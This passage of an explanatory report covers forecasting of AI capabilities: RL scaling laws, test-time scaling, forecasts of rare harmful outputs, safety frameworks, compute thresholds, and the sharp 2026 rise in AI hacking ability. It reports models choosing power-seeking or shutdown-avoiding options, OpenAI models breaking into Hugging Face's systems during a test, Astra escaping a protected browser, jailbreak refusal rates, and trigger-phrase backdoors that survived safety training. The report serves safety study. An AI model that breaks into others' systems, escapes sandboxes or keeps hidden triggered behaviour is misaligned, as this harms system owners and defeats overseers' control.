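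Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour) and used more than 400,000 in total. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. To measure the pass rate, they kept 1,000 problems out of training and sampled 16 answers to each.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that run gave a ceiling of 0.645, and a curve fitted to the whole run gave 0.655. The difference of one percentage point is within the study's error margin of two percentage points, which comes from three repeats of a smaller run.

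This test was easier than the size of the run suggests. With the fitted constants (a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and an efficiency of 1.70), the model had already made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours, and doubling the compute would bring it to 98%, so a forecast of no further change would have been close. The curve's roughly correct ceiling is more impressive, because a power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem.

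As with pretraining forecasts, a small error in the curve can cause a large error in the predicted timing. The table uses the fitted midpoint and efficiency, an invented starting pass rate of 0.30, and ceilings at the middle and both ends of the error margin.

| Target pass rate | GPU-hours if the ceiling is 0.625 | If it is 0.645 | If it is 0.665 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 14,400 | 13,200 | 12,200 |
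| 0.62 | 126,000 | 48,900 | 34,600 |
| 0.64 | Never reached | 131,000 | 50,600 |

The forecast is good for a threshold halfway up the curve and nearly useless for one close to the ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Increasing the limit on each answer from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645. This also moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300, so the run with longer answers looked worse at first. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

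One run trained the model on mathematics and code together, and performance on each followed its own curve. The fitted constants imply that after 2,000 GPU-hours the model had made 55% of its eventual gain in code but only 32% in mathematics. By 10,000 GPU-hours, it had made 88% of its gain in code and 93% in mathematics. The ceiling for mathematics was 0.595, compared with 0.610 in a run on mathematics alone, a difference within the error margin. This is about as close as the study comes to forecasting the order in which capabilities arrive. The result comes from a single mixture of tasks, and Khatri and colleagues call it preliminary.

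All these pass rates are for new problems from the same collections as the training problems. In runs that used fewer problems per training step, scores on separate benchmarks stalled while the pass rate on new problems from those collections kept rising. The curve also applies only while training stays stable. A widely used training recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its earlier progress would not have predicted the instability.

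### Tests of the curve in 2026

Khatri and colleagues left open how the curve depends on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that models pretrained on more tokens improved faster. Pretraining loss predicted scores after a lot of reinforcement learning better than it predicted scores beforehand. This suggests that developers could use a pretraining scaling law to predict a model's loss, then use that loss to predict how the model will respond to later training.

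Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the saturating curve with a simpler one that has no ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref)

Here C_ref is a reference amount of compute, and b is the gain for each unit increase in the logarithm of compute. The team fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then extended the runs to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so a developer could not have told from those steps whether a run would level off. After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics followed the curve without a ceiling more closely, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

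Forecasts over this short distance were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but much less so for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues point out that Khatri and colleagues validated their forecasts only on problems like those used in training. Cheng and colleagues also derive both curves mathematically as approximations that hold over a limited range of compute, which is a reason to distrust either curve far outside the range used for fitting.

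The longest extrapolation is for game-playing agents rather than language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained agents to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax, and forecast the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. They could not reliably extrapolate the average game score, because game designers award points for particular events and the total need not rise smoothly as an agent learns. They therefore had all the agents play the same levels, counted the higher scorer on each level as the winner, and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

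Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points for each tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. At those rates, an agent trained with ten times as much compute as another gets the higher score on about four levels out of five. But an Elo rating only compares agents with each other. To predict when an agent will be able to do a particular task, a forecaster would have to convert the rating back into a measure of success on that task. In these games that measure is the score, which could not be extrapolated.

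Zheng and colleagues also argue that scaling laws will not exist for every reinforcement learning environment. In Craftax, the best model size grew with compute overall but shrank over part of the range. They connect this to a known problem in which progress on one part of a task holds back progress on others.

### Whether training on mathematics improves other abilities

Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many benchmarks in other domains, one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but the gains did not extend to every domain.

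Training on chosen tasks reliably raised the intended ability but did not determine what happened to other abilities. The selectivity measured on one base model may therefore not apply to another, which is a serious difficulty for steering. A developer who trained a model to repair software flaws could not assume from these results either that its ability to attack software would stay the same or that it would rise.

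To explain the pattern, Cheng and colleagues use a simplified model in which an answer has two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. In the limiting case they analyse, training keeps only the strategies that the training problems support most, in the same proportions relative to one another as before. Suppose a base model approaches a coding problem with strategy X 50% of the time, Y 30% of the time and Z 20% of the time, and only Z works. If training on mathematics favours X and Z, the model will choose Z 29% of the time (20/70). If it favours X and Y, the model will never choose Z and can no longer solve the problem.

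The team checked this on 240 questions, using a language model to identify the strategy in each answer. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from all 16 of the base model's answers to the same question. Training may have created new strategies, but 16 answers are too few to rule out that the base model occasionally used them.

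Narrowing the range of strategies a model tries can also make it better on one attempt and worse over many. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, the rates are 60% and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 30%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the model almost certainly solves both before training and only the first afterward.

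This was the most common pattern in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, especially in mathematics, but there were exceptions. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, training Qwen on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. On a set of competitive programming problems, the share solved within 1,024 attempts moved in opposite directions depending on whether Qwen's training had included code. Krajewski and colleagues' formula for repeated attempts describes pretrained models, so it can't be used to predict these exceptions.

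### Two kinds of test-time scaling

A reasoning model can also improve its result by working longer on a single attempt. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, James Tillman of Forethought (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of model. Some benefit from extra computation only up to about the most they used on a task during training, while others keep improving well beyond that amount. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation.

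He defines the training amount, N, so that 99% of training compute went to tasks using no more than N each. This keeps one unusually long training task from setting the limit. He then describes compute extrapolation with two numbers, a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. The slope is the improvement beyond N divided by the improvement the earlier trend predicted. If the trend predicts a rise from 50% to 60% and the score reaches only 55%, the slope is 0.5.

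The clearest evidence he cites is *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), which compared two ways of training a small model on mathematics. With the standard method, the model could write up to 24,000 tokens per problem in training, and its score levelled off at about 30% when it was allowed more tokens in testing. With the other method, software repeatedly deleted all but the last part of the model's reasoning and let it continue. That model's score was still rising at 128,000 tokens, where it reached about 35%.

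Tillman thinks that leading developers achieved something similar around the end of 2025, at least in some domains, by having models summarise their own work when their context window fills up. He calls the evidence circumstantial, because developers don't publish how much computation their models use per task in training. One analysis he cites estimated that to match the improvement a person gets from working ten times longer, Claude Opus 4.5 needs 370 times as many tokens and Opus 4.6 needs 46 times as many, with wide error bars. However, the evaluation group METR found that summarising did not help GPT-5.1-Codex-Max complete longer tasks, although OpenAI had trained that model to do it.

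The distinction matters for safety tests before release. If extra computation stops helping at N, evaluators can give the model that much on each task and be fairly confident that they have seen its best performance. If the model keeps improving at 100 or 1,000 times N, a failed attempt at a dangerous task only shows that the model can't do it with the amount of computation they tried. Someone who uses more after release might succeed. Evaluators could instead measure how scores rise with computation on smaller tasks and extrapolate, but Tillman notes that most testing doesn't currently do this.

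Even in the reassuring case, anyone can run a model many times and keep the best result, however the model was trained. Tillman considers this method weak in general because it needs a reliable way to recognise a good answer. But results are easy to check for some dangerous tasks. For example, an attacker can see whether an attack on a computer system worked.

Repeated attempts also give a baseline for judging a single long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out that making ten times as many independent attempts always adds exactly 400 Elo points. If one person draws ten answers and another draws one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. The first person therefore wins ten times out of eleven, which corresponds to a 400-point advantage. An agent that gains less than 400 points from spending ten times as much computation on one long attempt is using that computation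 less efficiently than independent attempts would.

### Rare behaviours across many queries

Tests before release also use far fewer queries than a model receives afterwards. A harmful answer that appears once in a million queries will probably not show up in a test of a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such answers before anyone has seen one.

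The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. This can be measured even when it is tiny, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful text. The researchers convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line:

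log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the fraction of queries that score at least ψ, and a and b are fitted constants. Extending the line to a larger n predicts the score of the riskiest of n queries. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

The line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if it does so twice more, the riskiest query in 100,000 will produce the harmful answer 1.7% of the time.

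Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, its prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of models and numbers of queries, 72% of predictions were that close. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

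They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, across up to 90,000 sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. A model's answers to such questions may be a poor guide to what it would do when acting freely.

Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the forecasts correctly predicted three-quarters of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. All the forecasts assume that later queries resemble those in the test, but attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and Jones and colleagues did not test the method in that situation.

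### What a forecast has to specify

A forecast such as "a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will solve half of these tasks" leaves out most of what determines whether it is true. It has to specify the base model, because two models can respond in opposite ways to identical reinforcement learning. It also has to specify the tasks, recipe and amount of compute used in later training. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, changing only the numerical precision moved the performance ceiling by nine points.

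Forecasts should also account for tools and surrounding software. In *The Markovian Thinker*, the software that shortened the model's notes helped it keep improving. A forecast for a model alone may therefore be too low when a program manages the model's memory, runs its code or coordinates several copies of it.

Finally, the forecast has to state the computation allowed per task, including the length of each attempt, the number of attempts and the method for choosing among the results. Training compute, which some legal thresholds use, includes none of this. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that computation per task can rise because models are taking on larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or because running the model costs more relative to paying a person for the same task. Stating the budget as a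 share of that human cost separates the two and shows whether anyone is likely to pay for the predicted ability. For rare harmful behaviour, the forecast also has to state how many queries are expected and describe who will send them.

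## How developers and governments use capability forecasts

A forecast that specifies all of this is useful only if a developer or a government acts on it. The argument for acting concerns the order in which abilities arrive, and it grew out of an older idea about technology in general. Public documents from 2023 to 2026 show some of what companies and governments have done with forecasts, and the rapid rise in AI hacking ability in 2026 is a test of how much the forecasts helped.

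### The case for changing the order

Differential technological development, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means reducing the risks of new technologies by influencing the order in which they arrive. For example, a government that expects engineered viruses to become easier to make could first pay for faster vaccine development. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to AI in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They want to speed up the development of tools that help people see problems coming, such as forecasting systems, and tools that help rivals reach agreements, such as automated negotiation and treaty verification. They also want earlier protection against particular dangers, through tools such as automated safety research, better information security and screening for dangerous pathogens.

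They think someone might bring such a tool forward by only weeks or months if it has an obvious market, or by years if it is neglected, but they don't expect gains of decades. They argue that even a small gain could matter, because a risk-reducing ability might then arrive before the risk-creating ability it is meant to counter. Small differences in time also become large differences in ability when progress is fast. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every five months, a three-month head start means AI can complete tasks about 50% longer.

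Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest several ways to gain this time. People could collect training data for the chosen task, build tests that automatically grade a model's work, write the software that surrounds a model, or persuade companies to give the task more compute. They could also make a tool easier to use and trust, which matters because a protective ability does no good until people use it.

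Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explain why the proposal concentrates on speeding up good applications instead of slowing down bad ones. One group can speed something up alone, while a delay usually fails unless everyone takes part. But in the invented example of a protective and a dangerous ability, speeding up the protective one gained less time than slowing the dangerous one. Cutting the compute needed for the protective ability to a fifth left a 1.5-fold range of compute in which a model had only that ability. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers pass through that range in three and a half months. Filtering that slowed the dangerous ability 30-fold left a ninefold range, which lasts 19 months, but only if no competitor trains without the filter.

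Governments could do some of the steering themselves. Most proposals for an international AI project would give the project control of all training above some compute threshold, which would hold back helpful abilities along with dangerous ones. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note described as work in progress, proposes a monopoly only on training runs that exceed the threshold and also aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could do everything else, and governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage abilities such as forecasting and policy analysis. The note's first priority is controlling the automation of AI research, because full automation could make every other ability arrive too fast for people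 to respond.

The note offers two ways to write the rule. In one, a trusted company gets permission for a large run if it accepts oversight and agrees not to try to improve the automation of AI research. In the other, companies need no permission, but making a model that meaningfully improves this automation is illegal. The first depends on the company's intent, but a model can gain an ability that nobody was aiming for. The second depends heavily on forecasting, because without a good forecast a company would find out only after training that it had broken the law. The note argues that enforcement is feasible because so few companies can afford runs of this size that supervisors could work inside each one. But it acknowledges that the rule might miss some dangerous abilities, and that third parties might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one.

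### Objections to differential development

Many abilities, such as finding software flaws, serve both purposes, and in Ren and colleagues' comparison hazardous knowledge rose with general capability about as closely as moral knowledge did. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's proposal avoids part of this problem because it concerns applications. A system that screens orders for synthetic DNA needs general abilities that many models will share, but it also needs specialised data, an interface and an operator that laboratories trust. People can prepare all of these in advance, using a forecast of the general ability to judge when they must be ready. This is probably the most practical use of a capability forecast in the proposal, and it doesn't require anyone to separate two abilities in training. It helps less when the tool itself is dangerous. Forethought concedes, for example, that better coordination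 tools could help a small group seize and keep power.

Forecasts are also useful to companies that want to move faster. Ganguli and colleagues had argued that predictable loss makes large models a safer investment, and a scaling law that shows which data produces the best coding model is valuable to any company that sells one. In its appendices, Forethought responds by weighing the benefit of getting an application sooner against the harm of faster AI progress in general. A negotiation tool should have a tiny effect on overall progress, since it might attract some investment to AI but would also draw talented people away from other AI work. Automated research could have a large effect, which Forethought would count as a harm. This response addresses applications, though, and not published scaling laws, which anyone can use. Developers could show sensitive forecasts only to an auditor, but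 then outsiders could not check them.

The market is a further difficulty, because customers want models that are good at everything. It may also undo a deliberate push. If a charity pays for a better forecasting tool, companies that would have built one may work on something else, and progress returns to its old path. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept this and recommend applications that the market neglects, or work that is slow to automate, such as biological experiments. They add that the market may take a year or two to adjust, which could be long enough if the ability is needed at a particular moment. All of this is plausible, but neither of their texts gives an example of anyone deliberately changing the order in which two AI abilities arrived.

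A new training method can make the forecast, and the work based on it, obsolete. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the example of automated translation, where deep learning replaced the earlier tools. They recommend aiming for gains in the near future and investing in datasets, which remain useful for longer than software written for one model. This advice works well for the investment but only partly for the forecast. A well-designed test of a protective ability can stay useful through several changes of training method, but a curve fitted to its scores may become inaccurate after one, as the opposite effects of the same mathematics training on Qwen and Gemma suggest. Developers would therefore have to keep refitting the curve.

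### Forecasts in developers' safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that list which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set level. The clearest call for scaling laws in such a document is in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones. Many of its thresholds are blanks for a company to fill in, so it shows what METR considers reasonable rather than what any company does.

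A developer that adopts the template sets limits for its models' scores on ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU and on tests more closely related to weapons work, hacking and AI research. It then commits to "develop scaling laws to forecast how much training compute" its models would need to exceed those limits. It gives an outside auditor its scores and estimates every three to six months and sends regular forecasts to its chief executive.

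Stricter rules apply once a model passes one of the limits, or if the developer has specially trained it on chemical or biological data. Before each increase in scale, the developer writes a safety case, an argument that the larger model will not reach a hazardous level before the right safeguards are in place. The evidence includes test results, scaling laws and records of the model's behaviour, and a third party has to approve it. The developer repeats the full evaluation at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one evaluated. If the developer can't rule out a hazardous ability, it must add the safeguards or stop. Under the template, the developer also provides scaling laws that show how scores change with the effort put into drawing out an ability, which covers some of what a forecast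 based on training compute leaves out.

This use of forecasts can tolerate large errors. Suppose a developer wants to increase compute fourfold, and its forecast of the compute at which a hazardous ability appears could be off by a factor of five. The increase is safe if the forecast is more than 20 times the current model's compute. With fourfold annual growth, the developer would have to start adding safeguards a little over two years before it expects the ability. That may be expensive, but the developer can allow for a worse forecast by acting earlier. A developer has no such margin when it uses forecasts to choose which of two abilities to train first, because an error of the same size can reverse the order.

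OpenAI's frameworks have mentioned forecasting since the first, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which described processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. The introduction to the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead describes an approach to "tracking and preparing for" new capabilities, though this change of wording is weak evidence of a change in practice. OpenAI has acted on an expected capability at least once. In June 2025, it set out extra safeguards, testing and security while its models were still approaching the framework's High threshold for biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

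In METR's template and OpenAI's biology case, the abilities a model is expected to have determine when safeguards must be ready. Neither uses a forecast to decide which abilities a model should learn. Some developers change what their models learn to make them safer, as Anthropic did in its filtering experiments, but those experiments did not forecast when the targeted ability would appear.

### Compute thresholds in law

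Some laws use training compute as a rough forecast of danger. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The model's developer has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until the government revoked the order.

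Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without learning the company's secrets. Evading the threshold by using less compute generally produces a weaker model. The threshold also spares small companies, because training compute tracks cost. None of the alternatives they consider is as easy to measure so early, and tests of dangerous abilities can't be run until a model exists. But they call compute a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk, so they would use it to decide which models deserve scrutiny and then choose safeguards based on what that scrutiny finds.

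The right compute threshold also changes over time. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Regulators have a reason to raise it if models above it turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper computing brings many small developers over it.

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute toward regulatory thresholds, because the established scaling laws describe only pretraining and fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. Under the AI Act's explanatory text, all computation used to improve a model before release counts. Heim and Koessler's argument has weakened since 2024 because developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning. Even in 2024, they cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. By those estimates,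 a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Criticism of relying on these thresholds mostly concerns computation used after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU and US thresholds attach no duty to this computation. It suggests, using hypothetical figures, that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one that would otherwise need 10^26. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raised the same concern but pointed out that many methods eventually stop improving results, so most of a 100,000-fold increase in computation might be wasted on a GPT-4-level model. The more recent evidence of models that keep improving far beyond the amount of computation used in training makes that limit less reassuring. Ansari still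 considers training thresholds useful for finding models that deserve attention.

A law could also count the computation used in deployment. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests requiring cloud companies to track when the computation used to run a model exceeds the computation used to train it by a set amount. The paper predicts that this would work less well than pretraining thresholds do today, partly because developers are getting better at spreading computation over many locations.

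Compute thresholds are also weak tools for steering because they ignore what a model learned. Rathi and Radford's filtered and unfiltered models used the same compute, so a rule based on compute alone would apply equally to both and give a developer no reason to filter. Capability tests can distinguish such models. Companies may end up using both compute thresholds and capability tests. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU Act. Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it relies on the compute thresholds in these laws.

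### The pace of progress in hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to measure how fast AI models are getting better at hacking. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, uses self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit security weaknesses. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

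In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

A planner who relied on these rates would have expected much slower progress than occurred. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, which is about five and a half doublings from 16 minutes. Those doublings would take 44 months at the first rate and 26 at the second. But by May 2026, eight months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI does warn that its fitted curve is not a prediction.

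The measurements have weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The figures for the strongest models depend on the six longest tasks, and the models now do so well on those that AISI can't tell where their limit is. AISI also caps each task at 2.5 million tokens because without a cap the models succeed too often for it to calculate a length, but the cap makes them look weaker than they are. But the 4.7-month estimate changes little when any one model is left out, ranging from 4.1 to 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks give 4.2 months.

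AISI also runs two simulated attacks on small company networks that have no active defenders. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. No model, including an earlier version of Mythos Preview, had completed the second before, so a forecast tied to model releases could miss a jump in capability that happens between releases.

The trend is of little use for steering even if it holds, because it relates ability to time. The models came from different companies and differed in size, data and post-training at once, so a developer can't tell which of these raised hacking ability, or what would have raised defensive ability more.

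### How Anthropic and OpenAI judged their models

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its hacking abilities. They attribute these abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, and say the same improvements also made the model better at repairing flaws.

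The change from the previous model was abrupt. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In a test on about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs, Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten. Carlini and colleagues work for Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of the flaws they report because over 99% had no patch yet. But AISI tested the model independently and also found that it was a step up from earlier models.

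For a while, AI models' defensive abilities were ahead of their offensive ones, as advocates of differential development want. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was much better at exploiting them. A forecaster with only Opus 4.6's scores would have seen a success rate near zero for exploitation and had little basis for predicting the jump, much as with the emergent abilities on benchmarks.

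"Not explicitly train" is also a narrow claim. Anthropic deliberately trained for better programming, and it has not published the training data, which may well include a lot of text about security. Still, if the account is right, it is strong evidence that improving programming in general improves both abilities. It would also mean that a rule restricting only training runs that aim at a dangerous ability would not have covered this one.

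In Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by releasing the model first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers who maintain important software. This can work even when both abilities arrive in the same model, but defenders need time to use it. Professional testers check the most serious flaws before Anthropic reports them, and Anthropic may wait up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before it publishes the details. AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is only slightly longer than that maximum wait.

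OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra by testing the model itself. OpenAI's framework counts a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

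OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had decided that Astra did reach the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system. Neither announcement mentions a forecast from smaller models. OpenAI may have made one privately, but the evidence it gives for both decisions comes from a model that already had the ability.

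The results affected training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run, which OpenAI restarted on 28 August. Astra was one reason. Another was a separate incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and expand its monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

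These decisions were about when to continue and with what protections. OpenAI did not announce any change to the training data to weaken Astra's hacking or favour its defensive skills. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests. On tests that try to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused in 91.5% of cases, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricted advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to include a wider group of defenders later. These measures control who can use Astra's hacking ability, which remains in the model.

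### The cost of defence as models grow

Steering would also require forecasts of what protection costs. In October 2026, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated how the compute needed for one kind of defence grows with model size:

B(N) = aN^α

B is the compute spent on defence, N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. If training compute is proportional to N, defence takes a shrinking share of it as models grow when α is below 1, and a growing share when α is above 1.

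The defence here is adversarial training of classifiers, not network security. Classifiers are small models that sort text into categories, in this case spam and ordinary messages. A program alters messages until the classifier misclassifies them, the classifier trains on the altered messages, and the cycle repeats. Howe and colleagues had already published data from such runs on Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale registered his analysis before looking at the outcomes, then calculated how much compute each model needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10% or less.

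His estimate of α is 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The largest model had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so by this estimate it needed about 33 times as much compute for its defence. Defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. On three other classification tasks, the estimates were between 0.35 and 0.49, though one of them was too uncertain to draw a conclusion from.

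This is encouraging, but the evidence is narrow. Each size had only two runs, and the training and test attacks came from the same family. The number of training rounds also fell from 60 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest, which probably makes α look smaller than it is. With a weaker training procedure, no model reached the target.

Canale also shows why an estimate of α from small models could be too low for larger ones, even if it is accurate for the small ones. Suppose defence needs resources B = N^0.5 + 0.01N^1.5, where N is model size in multiples of the smallest model. At N = 1, the first term accounts for nearly all of B, and the local value of α is about 0.51. It rises to 1.0 at N = 100, where the two terms are equal, and to 1.49 at N = 10,000. Someone who had tested only the smallest models would conclude that defence takes a shrinking share of resources as models grow,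 when in fact that share eventually increases.

In a second experiment, Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters to correct several kinds of behaviour. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (α = −0.05). α was 0.48 for statements such as a wish for power and 0.89 for sycophancy, but the sycophancy estimate was too uncertain to show whether the relative compute falls with size. He also planted a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. Safety training removed it quickly when the trainer knew the phrase, but otherwise the behaviour survived at four of the five model sizes tested.

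All these exponents relate the resources needed for protection to the size of the model and leave out the attacker's resources. This matters especially for the classifiers, because Howe and colleagues found in the same experiments that attacks gained more from extra compute than adversarial training did.
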